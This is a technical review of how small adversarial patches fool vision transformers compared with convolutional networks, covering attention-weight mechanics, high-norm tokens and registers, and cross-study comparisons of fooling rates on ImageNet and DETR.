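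The idea of the proof is easiest to see when each token is a single number x and the attention score of two tokens is c · x(i) · x(j). If x(i) = 0, all its attention scores are 0, so all its weights are equal and its output is the mean of the N tokens. The derivative of that output with respect to x(i) is

c · Var(x) + 1/N,

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. Take c = 1 and 196 other tokens, half of them at 10 and half at −10. The derivative is about 100. Raising x(i) from 0 to 0.1 is enough to tip the weights towards the positive tokens and move the output from 0 to about 7.6. Spreading the other tokens further apart raises the derivative without limit.

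The theorem doesn't mean that a small patch can move a transformer's output arbitrarily far, because pixels have a limited range and dot-product attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, with a constant that depends on their range, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih point out. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers the restriction to bounded inputs unimportant in practice, since real inputs are always bounded. But a guarantee against patches also needs the bound to be small, and the bounds for attention grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The example in the theorem's proof also concerns a token's effect on its own output, whereas a patch attacker usually needs to change tokens elsewhere.

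### Why standard attacks underuse the attention weights

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, studied how well attackers exploit the two routes. The gradient of a head's output has one part from changes in the values, with the attention weights held constant, and another from changes in the weights, with the values held constant. In most layers of the models they examined, the part from the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part from the values. The difference shrinks towards the end of the network, to a factor of about four in the last layer of ViT-B, the base model.

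The softmax is largely why an attack that follows gradients works mostly through the values. A small change in a token's attention score changes its weight a by a · (1 − a) per point, which is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1. If all tokens have equal scores and each has a weight of 0.5%, this slope predicts that raising one token's score by 5.3 would increase its weight to about 3%, but the actual weight would be 50%. The attack may therefore never exploit the gain available through the weights.

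Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention head to find out when a single token can capture attention. The tokens had random entries with mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplied every entry by −w, and the key matrix multiplied every entry by w. The attacker could change each entry of one token by up to ε, and succeeded if that token received at least 99% of the attention weight from at least 95% of the queries. The required ε decreased as w increased, as the vectors got longer, and as μ moved further from zero.

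A short calculation shows why all three matter. Lowering every entry of the attacked token by ε raises its attention score, averaged over the queries, by

w² · ε · μ · √d.

If μ = 0, moving a key raises its attention score for about half the queries and lowers it for the others, so the average change is zero. If μ is large, the queries lie close together and far from the keys, so moving one key towards them raises its attention score for nearly all of them.

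Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. Their vectors are long, and the learned offsets after normalisation keep tokens from being centred on zero. The size of the projection weights can be measured by the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which is the most they can stretch a vector. In the first layer, Lovisotto and colleagues measured 61 for ViT-B, compared with 0.8 for the same architecture with random weights. The value was 175 for DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but a training method designed for ImageNet alone. By the sixth layer, the values had fallen to 4.8 for ViT-B and 28.7 for DeiT-B, compared with 1.2 for random weights.

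A large singular value means that attention scores are very sensitive to changes in some direction, but a patch may not be able to move its token in that direction. DeiT-B has larger singular values than ViT-B in all six layers measured, yet it resisted patches better.

### Results on classifiers

The attack by Lovisotto and colleagues aims both to cause a wrong answer and to raise the attention scores between the other tokens' queries and the key of the token under the patch. It uses the scores before the softmax, where the gradient doesn't vanish. One version weights all queries equally, and another uses only the class token's query.

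The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, each attacked with a 16×16 patch in the top left corner that covered exactly one of the transformer's squares. An attack succeeded if the network predicted any wrong class. The table gives the share of all images that each network still classified correctly. The improved standard attack adds momentum, combining the gradients from successive steps. The attack in the last column adds the goal of attracting the class token's attention.

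| Network | Patch's share of image | No patch | Standard attack | Improved standard attack | With attention goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-T | 0.5% | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384×384 | 0.17% | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 0.5% | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
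| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384×384 | 0.17% | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

A patch covering 0.5% of the image fools ViT-B 99.9% of the time and ResNet-50 39% of the time. Much of the damage doesn't depend on the goal of changing the attention weights. Just adding momentum to the attack reduces ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%, and the attention goal then removes another 3 points. The attention goal's largest additional effect is on ViT-B with 384×384 images, where accuracy falls from 13.2% to 1.9%. Standard attacks don't take full advantage of the attention weights, but a better search makes up for most of this on several models.

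The gap between the networks also depends on where the patch is. Moving it from the corner to the centre of the image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B's stayed near zero and DeiT-B's went from 13.1% to 11.7%. This fits the earlier calculation for averaged features, in which pixels near a corner have less influence than those in the middle. The networks also differ in their training, so a fair test of the architectures needs models trained the same way.

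Smaller patches in the same corner separate the effect of size from that of reach:

| Patch size | Share of image area | ViT-B accuracy | DeiT-B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 13.1% |
| 14×14 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 24.2% |
| 12×12 | 0.3% | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| 10×10 | 0.2% | 22.3% | 52.8% |
| 8×8 | 0.13% | 50.1% | 65.3% |

Each of these patches lies within a single square, and global attention lets them all influence tokens at any distance. ViT-B's fooling rate still falls from 99.9% to 41% as the patch shrinks, probably because an 8×8 patch covers only a quarter of the pixels used to compute its square's token, so it can't change the token's vector as much.

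When the attack had to produce one particular class, ViT-B and ResNet-50 were almost equally vulnerable. The improved standard attack succeeded on 42.7% of images for ViT-B and 38.9% for ResNet-50, and the attention goal made little difference. Diverting attention from the image may be enough to make the model miss the right class, but producing a specific wrong class also requires a value that carries evidence for that class. Lovisotto and colleagues instead suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two goals. They tried only one target class, which may not be typical.

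### One token in an object detector

The clearest evidence that a patch can act by redirecting attention comes from attacks on DETR, an object detector in which a transformer processes the positions of a convolutional network's feature map as tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch near the top left corner of 100 photographs and tried to make the detector miss objects. They ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the results reflect its effect elsewhere in the image. The part of the attack's objective that targeted attention covered only the first transformer layer and one token out of at least 625.

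They tested DETR with two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and with a version of each whose feature map is twice as fine. The table gives mean average precision, which combines how reliably and how accurately the detector finds objects of all classes. The patches cover less than 0.64% and 0.36% of the image.

| Convolutional part | No patch | 64×64, standard | 64×64, with attention goal | 48×48, standard | 48×48, with attention goal |
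|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-50, finer map | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 27.7 | 18.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 37.9 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-101, finer map | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 41.3 | 17.1 |

With ResNet-101, an attack optimized only for the attention goal without using the detector's output was just as effective with the 64×64 patch, reducing precision to 2.1.

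Lovisotto and colleagues then replaced only the targeted token with its counterpart from the image without a patch. For ResNet-101 and the 64×64 patch, this raised precision under the attention attack from 2.1 to 48.9, close to the 54.4 without an attack. Under the standard attack, the same replacement raised precision only from 31.8 to 33.4. The attention attack therefore worked almost entirely through one token, while the standard attack spread its effect over many.

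Even with the attention goal, every version of DETR lost more precision to the 64×64 patch than to the 48×48 one.

### How far attention reaches in trained networks

A network that can connect distant tokens may still attend mainly to nearby ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured this with attention distance, the average distance in pixels between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over a 224×224 image, the distance is about 117 pixels.

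Raghu and colleagues found that in transformers trained on 300 million images, some heads in the lowest layers attended over short distances and others over long ones, while all heads in the highest layers attended over long distances. When they trained the larger models only on ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, even the early layers had no local heads. Local attention in these models therefore came from training on enough data, not from the architecture.

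The training method can have the same effect without more data. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small transformers on CIFAR-100 and divided the attention distance by the diagonal of the grid, so attention spread evenly over the grid gives about 0.42. The most local head had a distance of 0.316 with basic training and 0.008 with a modern training method, which means that under the modern method each token attended almost entirely to itself. The cause was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The distance was 0.024 or less in every version with CutMix and 0.21 or more in every version without it. CutMix also trains a network on images with a foreign region, so it could change the response to adversarial patches in other ways.

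Attention distances vary among self-supervised networks, which are trained on images without labels. *Keypoint Aware Masked Image Modelling* (2024) measured these distances in base-size transformers. In the last layers, the distance was about 64 pixels after training with SimMIM, which reconstructs hidden parts of images, and 118 pixels after training with MoCo, which learns to match different views of the same image. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with the same final architecture and found that attention also depended on whether they started at full depth or gained layers during training. In networks trained to reconstruct images, adding layers gradually led to repeated alternation between local and global attention. In DINOv3, another self-supervised model, it made the change from local to global attention happen earlier.

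Effective receptive fields look more local than attention distances suggest, because they include the skip connections. Raghu and colleagues found that the fields of a vision transformer become much more global about halfway through the network but keep a strong peak at the token's own square. The peak was far weaker when they measured the attention output before the skip connection. In *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023), Kim, Choi and colleagues likewise found that most of the influence on a central token comes from its own square, with nearby squares contributing more than distant ones. When they replaced the learned position information with random numbers, nearby squares no longer contributed more. Larger models had wider fields, but only after training. In *VisionHOPE* (2026), which averaged gradients over 50,000 images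 of 512×512 pixels, the field of the small DeiT model at an early stage was also concentrated around the centre.

Such a narrow field gives little protection against a patch. The measurements are for image tokens, but the classifier usually computes its answer from the class token. They also describe the attention weights on ordinary images, and a patch can change those weights. The derivative of the softmax predicted an attention weight of 3% when the true weight was 50%, so measuring the field with gradients can miss most of a patch's effect through attention.

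How evenly a network spreads its attention may matter more than how far that attention reaches. *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on anomaly detection and not the certified defence of the same name, sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token drew on in the last layer of a base-size transformer. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks fell as this number rose. But the groups contained different images, so some other property of the scans could explain the trend.

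### High-norm tokens and registers

In many large transformers, a few tokens attract strong attention even without an attack. These tokens have unusually long vectors (high norms) and mostly appear in uniform areas of background. *$A^2$* (2026) reports that in large models from the self-supervised DINOv2 family, attention in the last layer peaks outside the box around the object on more than 80% of images. The problem varies with training. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) finds that such artefacts badly disturb the attention maps of DeiT III, trained on labelled images, and CLIP, trained on captioned images, but affect only a single square in its DINOv2 example.

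Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced these high-norm tokens to a few neurons. In one CLIP-type model, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer consistently produced the high norms. The researchers could move a high-norm token to any square by editing the activations of such neurons, and the class token's attention moved with it.

High-norm tokens contain little information about their own square but much about the whole image. In DINOv2, a simple classifier that used only a high-norm token identified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre and 85.6% for the class token. The network's accuracy also depends on these tokens. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the neurons without providing a substitute, the CLIP-type model's accuracy fell by about 20%.

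Registers are extra tokens that don't come from any part of the image and take over this role. A network usually learns them during training, but Jiang and colleagues added one after training by moving the high norms into it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that registers relocate the strong attention without removing it.

In principle, a register could make it harder for a patch to draw attention. If another token holds 99% of the weight in a head, a patched token needs an attention score 9.9 higher than the ordinary tokens, rather than 5.3 higher, to take half the weight. This assumes that the patch can't also lower the register's score. High-norm tokens have the same effect in a network without registers, so adding registers might change little.

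Jiang and colleagues showed that strong attention to a place doesn't always increase its influence on the decision. They used about 1,000 photographs with misleading words written on objects, which made CLIP choose the class the words named in 50.5% of cases. When they located the text and moved high-norm tokens onto it, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text with a plain colour. The tokens there attracted attention but no longer carried the words. To do damage, a patch needs both a high attention weight and a harmful value, so an attention map alone can't show how harmful it is. The words were ordinary writing, and an attacker who optimised a patch against this defence might get around it.

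Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) observe in *STRAP-ViT* that tokens under a patch differ statistically from the rest. Their defence transforms the most unusual tokens, and it kept the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 under attack within 2% to 3% of their accuracy without patches. They tested four attacks, including those of Brown and colleagues and of Karmon and colleagues, but none that targets attention scores directly.

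Evidence on self-supervised training itself is mixed. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which training with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, made classifiers no more secure against adversarial examples than training with labels. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attacked four models of the same size after adapting each to decide whether an image shows a person:

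| Original training | People missed with a patch |
|---|---|
| Labels, larger ImageNet-21k collection | 40.04% |
| DINOv3, self-supervised | 65.17% |
| Labels, ImageNet | 66.40% |
| DINO, self-supervised | 99.97% |

The two self-supervised models differ from each other more than DINOv3 differs from either model trained with labels, so the absence of labels doesn't explain the results. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the image and could hide much of the person, so the figures are a poor guide to how small patches act through attention. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) points out that registers were meant to improve a network's features, not its resistance to attack, and trains separate extra tokens to resist attacks. DINOv2 exists with and without registers, so optimising small patches separately for each version could test whether registers themselves weaken a patch.

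## Transformers and convolutional networks under the same patches

In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, a 16×16 patch in the corner of a 224×224 image (0.5% of its area) fooled ViT-B almost every time and ResNet-50 less than half the time. But the two networks were trained on different data with different methods, so the gap may not come from their architectures.

Training techniques that barely affect a network's accuracy can change how easily a patch fools it. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two common techniques: weight standardisation, which rescales the kernels, and group normalisation, which rescales the feature maps. A patch fooled the network on 51.3% of images with weight standardisation alone and on 71.1% with both techniques. Accuracy without a patch was about 94% in both cases.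 Some well-known convolutional networks use both techniques and standard vision transformers use neither, so comparing ready-made networks can be misleading.

### Two pairs with the same training

Gu and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet with the recipe developed for DeiT. The first pair is DeiT-small (22 million weights, 79.9% accuracy) and ResNet-50 (25 million weights, 78.8% accuracy). The second pair, DeiT-tiny (5 million weights, 72.2% accuracy) and ResNet-18 (12 million weights, 69.4% accuracy), is less closely matched.

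The attack followed the method of Karmon and colleagues. It filled one or more squares of the transformer's grid with random noise, then changed the pixels in up to 10,000 small steps to lower the probability of the correct class. The results include only images that both networks classified correctly.

| Squares attacked | Share of image | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
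| 1 | 0.5% | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 99.9% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

One square fools DeiT-small about as often as two squares fool ResNet-50, and two squares fool DeiT-small more often than four fool ResNet-50. With matched training, the attacker therefore needs roughly half the area, or less, to fool the transformer equally often. For a square patch, half the area means a side about 30% shorter. The squares in these attacks may be separate, but Gu and colleagues also enlarged a single contiguous patch, which fooled DeiT more often until both networks failed every time.

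The transformers were also easier to push towards a particular class. With one square and a random target class, the attack succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet-50. Lovisotto and colleagues had found almost no difference in their targeted test, but they used only one target class, on networks with different training.

Gradients hint at where the difference comes from. Gu and colleagues summed the absolute gradients of the predicted class over the attacked image and measured the share under the patch.

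| Patch size | Share of image area | Share of gradient, ResNet-50 | Share of gradient, DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 0.5% | 0.55% | 2.21% |
| 32×32 | 2.0% | 2.08% | 6.31% |

For ResNet-50, the patch's share of the gradient almost equals its share of the image area, as expected of a network that averages its local features. In DeiT-small, a pixel under the patch has three to four times the average influence. The patch has evidently made the network more sensitive to the region it covers, as it would if it drew attention weight towards its token.

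Global reach alone doesn't seem to produce this weakness. Gu and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into the same squares and lets every token influence every other in each layer. Its mixing weights are fixed, whereas a patch can change the attention weights in a transformer. One attacked square fooled the base-size Mixer on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. Mixer-base and DeiT-small also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, but it is still evidence against the idea that a patch needs less area merely because its influence can travel further.

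### Ordinary damage reverses the order

Transformers cope better than convolutional networks with ordinary, non-adversarial corruption in square patches of an image. Gu and colleagues tested this by applying 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen patches in 10,000 images.

| Squares corrupted | Share of image | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
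| 96 | 49% | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| 160 | 82% | 22.1% | 43.4% |
| 196 | 100% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

Four corrupted squares changed hardly any predictions in either network, while four adversarial squares fooled DeiT-small every time. Hiding part of the image therefore explains almost none of the fooling at these patch sizes.

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their example images, DeiT gave less attention to corrupted squares on the object and more to adversarial ones, while ResNet treated corrupted squares like any others. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues report a similar tolerance in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), where DeiT-B's accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 75.5% when they removed a random half of each image.

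Networks without attention can also achieve such tolerance. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes purely convolutional networks that matched or beat transformers on images unlike the training data. These networks cut the input into squares and use larger kernels and fewer activation and normalisation layers. The tests used images that were unusual as a whole, not images with damaged squares, but the results suggest that attention may not explain everything a transformer does well.

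### Position in the image

Gu and colleagues mapped the fooling rate at each of the 196 grid positions. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were most vulnerable near the centre of the image and less so towards the edges. Each of the two DeiT models was about equally vulnerable at all positions.

ImageNet photographs usually show their main object in the middle, which could explain why ResNet was most vulnerable to patches there. To check, Gu and colleagues selected images with objects in the corners, and ResNet-18 was still most vulnerable at the centre of the image. DeiT-tiny's vulnerability map also stayed uniform on images with objects exactly in the centre.

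This part of the evidence fits the effective-field account well, because in a convolutional network pixels near the edge influence fewer local features than pixels in the middle. In a transformer, the class token can draw on any image token directly, so pixels near the edge don't have this disadvantage. However, the maps show where a patch has influence, but not whether it has to fill an effective field.

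### The token grid

Moving a finished patch gives a very different result. Gu and colleagues shifted patches in one direction without changing their pixels and measured how often they still worked:

| Patch size | Shift | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 (0.5%) | 1 pixel | 0.27% | 2.54% | 0.06% | 0.22% |
| 16×16 (0.5%) | 16 pixels | 8.43% | 29.15% | 0.31% | 0.46% |
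| 16×16 (0.5%) | 32 pixels | 4.26% | 18.19% | 0.48% | 0.56% |
| 112×112 (25%) | 4 pixels | 5.25% | 12.75% | 6.25% | 11.25% |
| 112×112 (25%) | 16 pixels | 34.5% | 54% | 5.75% | 11.5% |
| 112×112 (25%) | 64 pixels | 22% | 30.75% | 6% | 9.5% |

A shift of one pixel ruins the patch on every network, but a shift of 16 pixels weakens it much less on the transformers. The token grid can explain this difference, but the width of a receptive field can't. A 16-pixel shift moves the patch exactly one square along the grid, so it produces the same token as before, apart from the vector that encodes its position. After a one-pixel shift, every pixel of the pattern is multiplied by the weight intended for its neighbour.

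ResNet-50 also has a grid, with local features 32 pixels apart, but its adversarial patches become almost useless when shifted by 32 pixels. This is probably because their effect also depends on the surrounding pixels, which change when the patch moves. The same dependence made Karmon and colleagues' patches fail on new images.

DeiT-small's fooling rate drops from 61.5% to about 8% after the aligned patches are shifted, so Gu and colleagues' description of them as "still highly effective" is too strong. The pattern's effect evidently also depends on its position and the image around it.

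When Gu and colleagues placed a 16×16 patch at random, so that it usually covered parts of four squares in the transformer's grid, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. ResNet-50 doesn't use this grid, so its rate should stay near 30.6%. On that assumption, alignment accounts for a little under half of the gap between the two networks. These tests don't measure the minimum patch size, which would require optimising the patch at the position where it is tested.

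Alignment should also matter less as patches grow. A patch of 31×31 pixels (1.9% of the image) contains at least one complete square wherever it lies.

### How many pixels change, and by how much

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explored which kinds of change favour one architecture over the other. Its attack on transformers selects the square whose token receives the most attention weight from the other tokens in the fifth layer. On convolutional networks, it selects the square with the largest gradients. The table gives the share of 2,500 ImageNet images that each network still classified correctly when the attack aimed only to cause a wrong answer.

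| Network | 1 square | 2 squares | 4 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (tiny) | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 12.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-S (small) | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| DeiT-B (base) | 22.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers are consistently more vulnerable than convolutional networks, but the two largest networks are nearly equally vulnerable when one square is attacked. DeiT-B has the same global attention as DeiT-S but still classifies over three times as many images correctly under attack, so attention alone doesn't determine how large a patch an attack needs. The networks were also trained differently, because the comparison used their published weights.

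A second goal, to raise the attention weight on the attacked token, helped only a little, lowering DeiT-B's accuracy under attack from 22.1% to 19.0%. When Fu and colleagues added the two goals together without adjustment, accuracy rose to 63.5% because the goals required conflicting changes to the pixels. The version that reached 19.0% removes the part of the gradient that causes the conflict.

Choosing the square carefully mattered more for convolutional networks than for transformers. Replacing a random square with a carefully chosen one lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.6% to 24.0%, but DeiT-S's only from 7.4% to 6.3%. This is consistent with the even position maps for DeiT.

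#### Density

Fu and colleagues then limited how many pixels the attack could change within a single square, which contains 256.

| Pixels changed in one square | DeiT-S still correct | ResNet-50 still correct |
|---|---|---|
| about 25 | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| about 50 | 59.7% | 49.0% |
| about 150 | 26.8% | 30.7% |
| about 200 | 16.6% | 26.5% |
| 256 | 6.3% | 24.0% |

When few pixels are changed, ResNet-50 is more vulnerable than DeiT-S. DeiT-S becomes the more vulnerable network somewhere between 50 and 150 changed pixels. Changing the last 50 or so pixels of the square hardly helps the attacker against ResNet-50 but removes most of DeiT-S's remaining correct answers. Changing a few pixels alters a token only slightly, whereas changing the whole square gives the attacker almost complete control over it.

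Another experiment kept the number of changed pixels at about 250, or 0.5% of the image, but increased the number of squares they could occupy.

| Squares the pixels may occupy | DeiT-S still correct | ResNet-50 still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| all 196 | 3.6% | 0.2% |

This is the paper's most informative result about receptive fields. Confining the changes to one small region greatly weakens the attack against ResNet-50 but only slightly weakens it against DeiT-S. This is the pattern one would expect if a patch's limited reach protects convolutional networks, while attention spreads a patch's influence over the whole image.

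Another possible explanation is that ResNet-50 has more very sensitive pixels. Within one square, the attack has to use nearly all the pixels, but across the whole image it can pick the 250 most sensitive of about 50,000. Scattering the pixels at random would show the effect of spreading them out without letting the attack choose the most sensitive ones. The attack's search was also imperfect. Any set of pixels allowed in 16 squares is also allowed in all 196, so DeiT-S's rise from 1.4% to 3.6% can't reflect real resistance.

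#### Strength

Which network is more robust also depends on how far each pixel may change. When Fu and colleagues limited the change in one square to 8 of 255 brightness levels, 66.8% of DeiT-S's answers were correct, compared with 51.2% of ResNet-50's. With a limit of 128 levels, the figures were 14.5% and 24.6%. An attack through the attention weights would produce this pattern, since the softmax responds weakly to small changes in an attention score and strongly to large ones.

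Gu and colleagues found the opposite order at the lower limit. With changes of up to 8 levels in one square, they fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Gu and colleagues trained their ResNet with DeiT's recipe, whereas Fu and colleagues used the published network. Fu and colleagues also attacked the network's most sensitive square. The finding that transformers resist weak changes better may therefore be due more to training than to attention.

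### What a stronger search finds

Croce and Hein searched much more thoroughly for vulnerable positions in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022). For each of 1,000 images, they tried a 16×16 patch at 196 positions aligned with the token grid and at 169 positions centred on the grid's crossing points, where the patch covers a quarter of each of four neighbouring token squares. They ran 20 attack steps at every position, then 480 more at the most promising fifth of each group. The attack minimised the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

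The same patch size gives very different results in the three studies. The fooling rates below for the last two studies are approximate, calculated from the accuracies with and without a patch.

| Study | Position | DeiT-small fooled | ResNet-50 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Average over the grid | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | One selected square | 92% | 68% |
| Croce and Hein | Best of 365 positions | 100% | 98% |

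With 16-pixel patches, Croce and Hein reduced the accuracy of DeiT-S to 0% and that of ResNet-50 to 1.2%. The minimum patch size over all positions is therefore at most 16 pixels for both networks on nearly every image, and the transformer's disadvantage almost disappears at this size. This is consistent with the results of Gu and colleagues, because if an attack at a typical position succeeds on 31% of images, an attack at the best of several hundred positions can easily succeed on nearly all of them. The networks' minimum sizes could still differ below 16 pixels, but finding a difference would require the same search with smaller patches.

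Part of the variation also comes from the optimisation. DeiT-small had nearly the same training in all three studies, but Fu and colleagues fooled it about 91% of the time even with a randomly chosen square, compared with 61.5% for Gu and colleagues. The choice of images may also contribute, since Gu and colleagues counted only those that both networks had classified correctly.

A weak search had also made one transformer, DeiT-B, look resistant. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 13.1% with a patch in the top left corner. Croce and Hein reduced it to 0% with a patch of the same size in the same position.

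#### One whole square or parts of four

Croce and Hein's figures only weakly support their claim that an attacker does better to cover parts of several squares than to fill one. Both placements fooled the normally trained DeiT-S on every image, and the aligned patches, which fill one square, produced much larger errors. The advantage appears on XCiT-S, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of tokens and which uses small convolutions to pass information between neighbouring squares. 6.7% of its answers stayed correct under aligned patches, compared with 4.9% under patches that covered parts of four squares.

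A DeiT-S trained to resist adversarial noise showed a similar difference, keeping 24.7% with aligned patches and 22.5% with unaligned ones. Each gap is about 20 images, but the results show that partial control of several tokens can be more effective than full control of one, even though the attacker had slightly fewer unaligned positions to choose from. An attacker who can place the patch freely should therefore try both aligned and unaligned positions.

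Training against noise changes the order of the networks too. At the best position of either kind, Croce and Hein report these accuracies for networks with such training:

| Network | Main operation | Still correct with a 16×16 patch |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 21.9% |
| DeiT-S | Attention between tokens | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S | Attention between channels, convolution | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 14.5% |

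ResNet-50 is now the easiest to fool, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with larger kernels, is as easy to fool as DeiT-S. The networks come from several research groups with different training schedules, so small gaps mean little. Still, the table shows that fooling a transformer doesn't always take a smaller patch than fooling a convolutional network.

### Evidence in favour of transformers

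In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues tested a different kind of patch. Their Texture Patch Attack optimises the pattern of each patch, while older attacks of this type used single-colour patches. Under this attack, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of images correctly and an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 19.7% correctly. These figures alone would make the transformer look much safer.

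Most of the difference came from training. Adding CutMix, which pastes rectangles from other images into the training images, raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 29.4 percentage points. With both CutMix and RandAug, which randomly distorts the training images, ResNet-50 reached 52.4% and overtook DeiT-S. Training on images with pasted rectangles apparently teaches a network not to rely on every part of the image.

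Gu and colleagues trained both of their networks the same way, and DeiT was still clearly more vulnerable. The studies probably disagree because they used different attacks. Gu and colleagues used the network's gradients to adjust every pixel of a tiny square, which can produce a token that draws attention. A search for effective textures may rarely find such a token, and without one, a transformer can handle the patch much like ordinary damage.

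#### One patch for all images

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* reports that DeiT-T, DeiT-B and another transformer resisted universal, untargeted patches better than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. This is compatible with the results for single images. A patch made for one image can exploit that image's queries and keys, but Gu and colleagues found that 16×16 patches made this way fooled DeiT-small on only 2.1% of other images. A universal patch needs a pattern that works across scenes, and an attacker who also varies its position can't rely on the patch lining up with the token grid.

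Training affects resistance to universal patches as well. Naseer and colleagues compared the usual DeiT-S with one trained on stylised images, which made it rely more on shape and less on texture. The usual version resisted the patches significantly better.

Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, made the attacker's task even harder by requiring one patch to produce a chosen class on any image and at any position. Shao trained a small network to turn random noise into a patch, instead of adjusting the pixels directly, and pasted the patch at a random place in every training image.

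| Patch size | Share of image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80×80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Earlier universal patches for convolutional networks needed to cover about 10% of the image, and ViT-B needs a patch of roughly that size too. The experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but global attention clearly doesn't make a tiny universal patch sufficient. A 48×48 patch contains at least four complete token squares at any position, yet it produced the target class in ViT-B only 6.7% of the time. Controlling a few tokens is not enough when the same pattern has to produce that class in every scene and at every alignment with the squares.

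Making an adversarial patch for a transformer does not require exact alignment, since Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images with patches at random positions. Moving a finished patch does require it, but Shao presents exact alignment as a requirement of all earlier patches for transformers.

### Swin and the meaning of a size curve

Swin, which limits each attention step to a small window, ranks differently in robustness between studies. In Shao's experiment, fooling Swin-B takes a much smaller patch than fooling ViT-B. Gu and colleagues found that one 16×16 square fooled Swin no more often than it fooled convolutional networks, and far less often than it fooled DeiT.

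The patches in the two studies have to do different things. A single square made for one image seems to work best by capturing attention across the whole image, which Swin's windows prevent. A large universal patch has to supply strong evidence for the target class, and windows offer little protection against that. Shao suggests that Swin's emphasis on fine local detail makes it more vulnerable. Training differences could also contribute, because Gu and colleagues trained their own models, while Shao used published ones.

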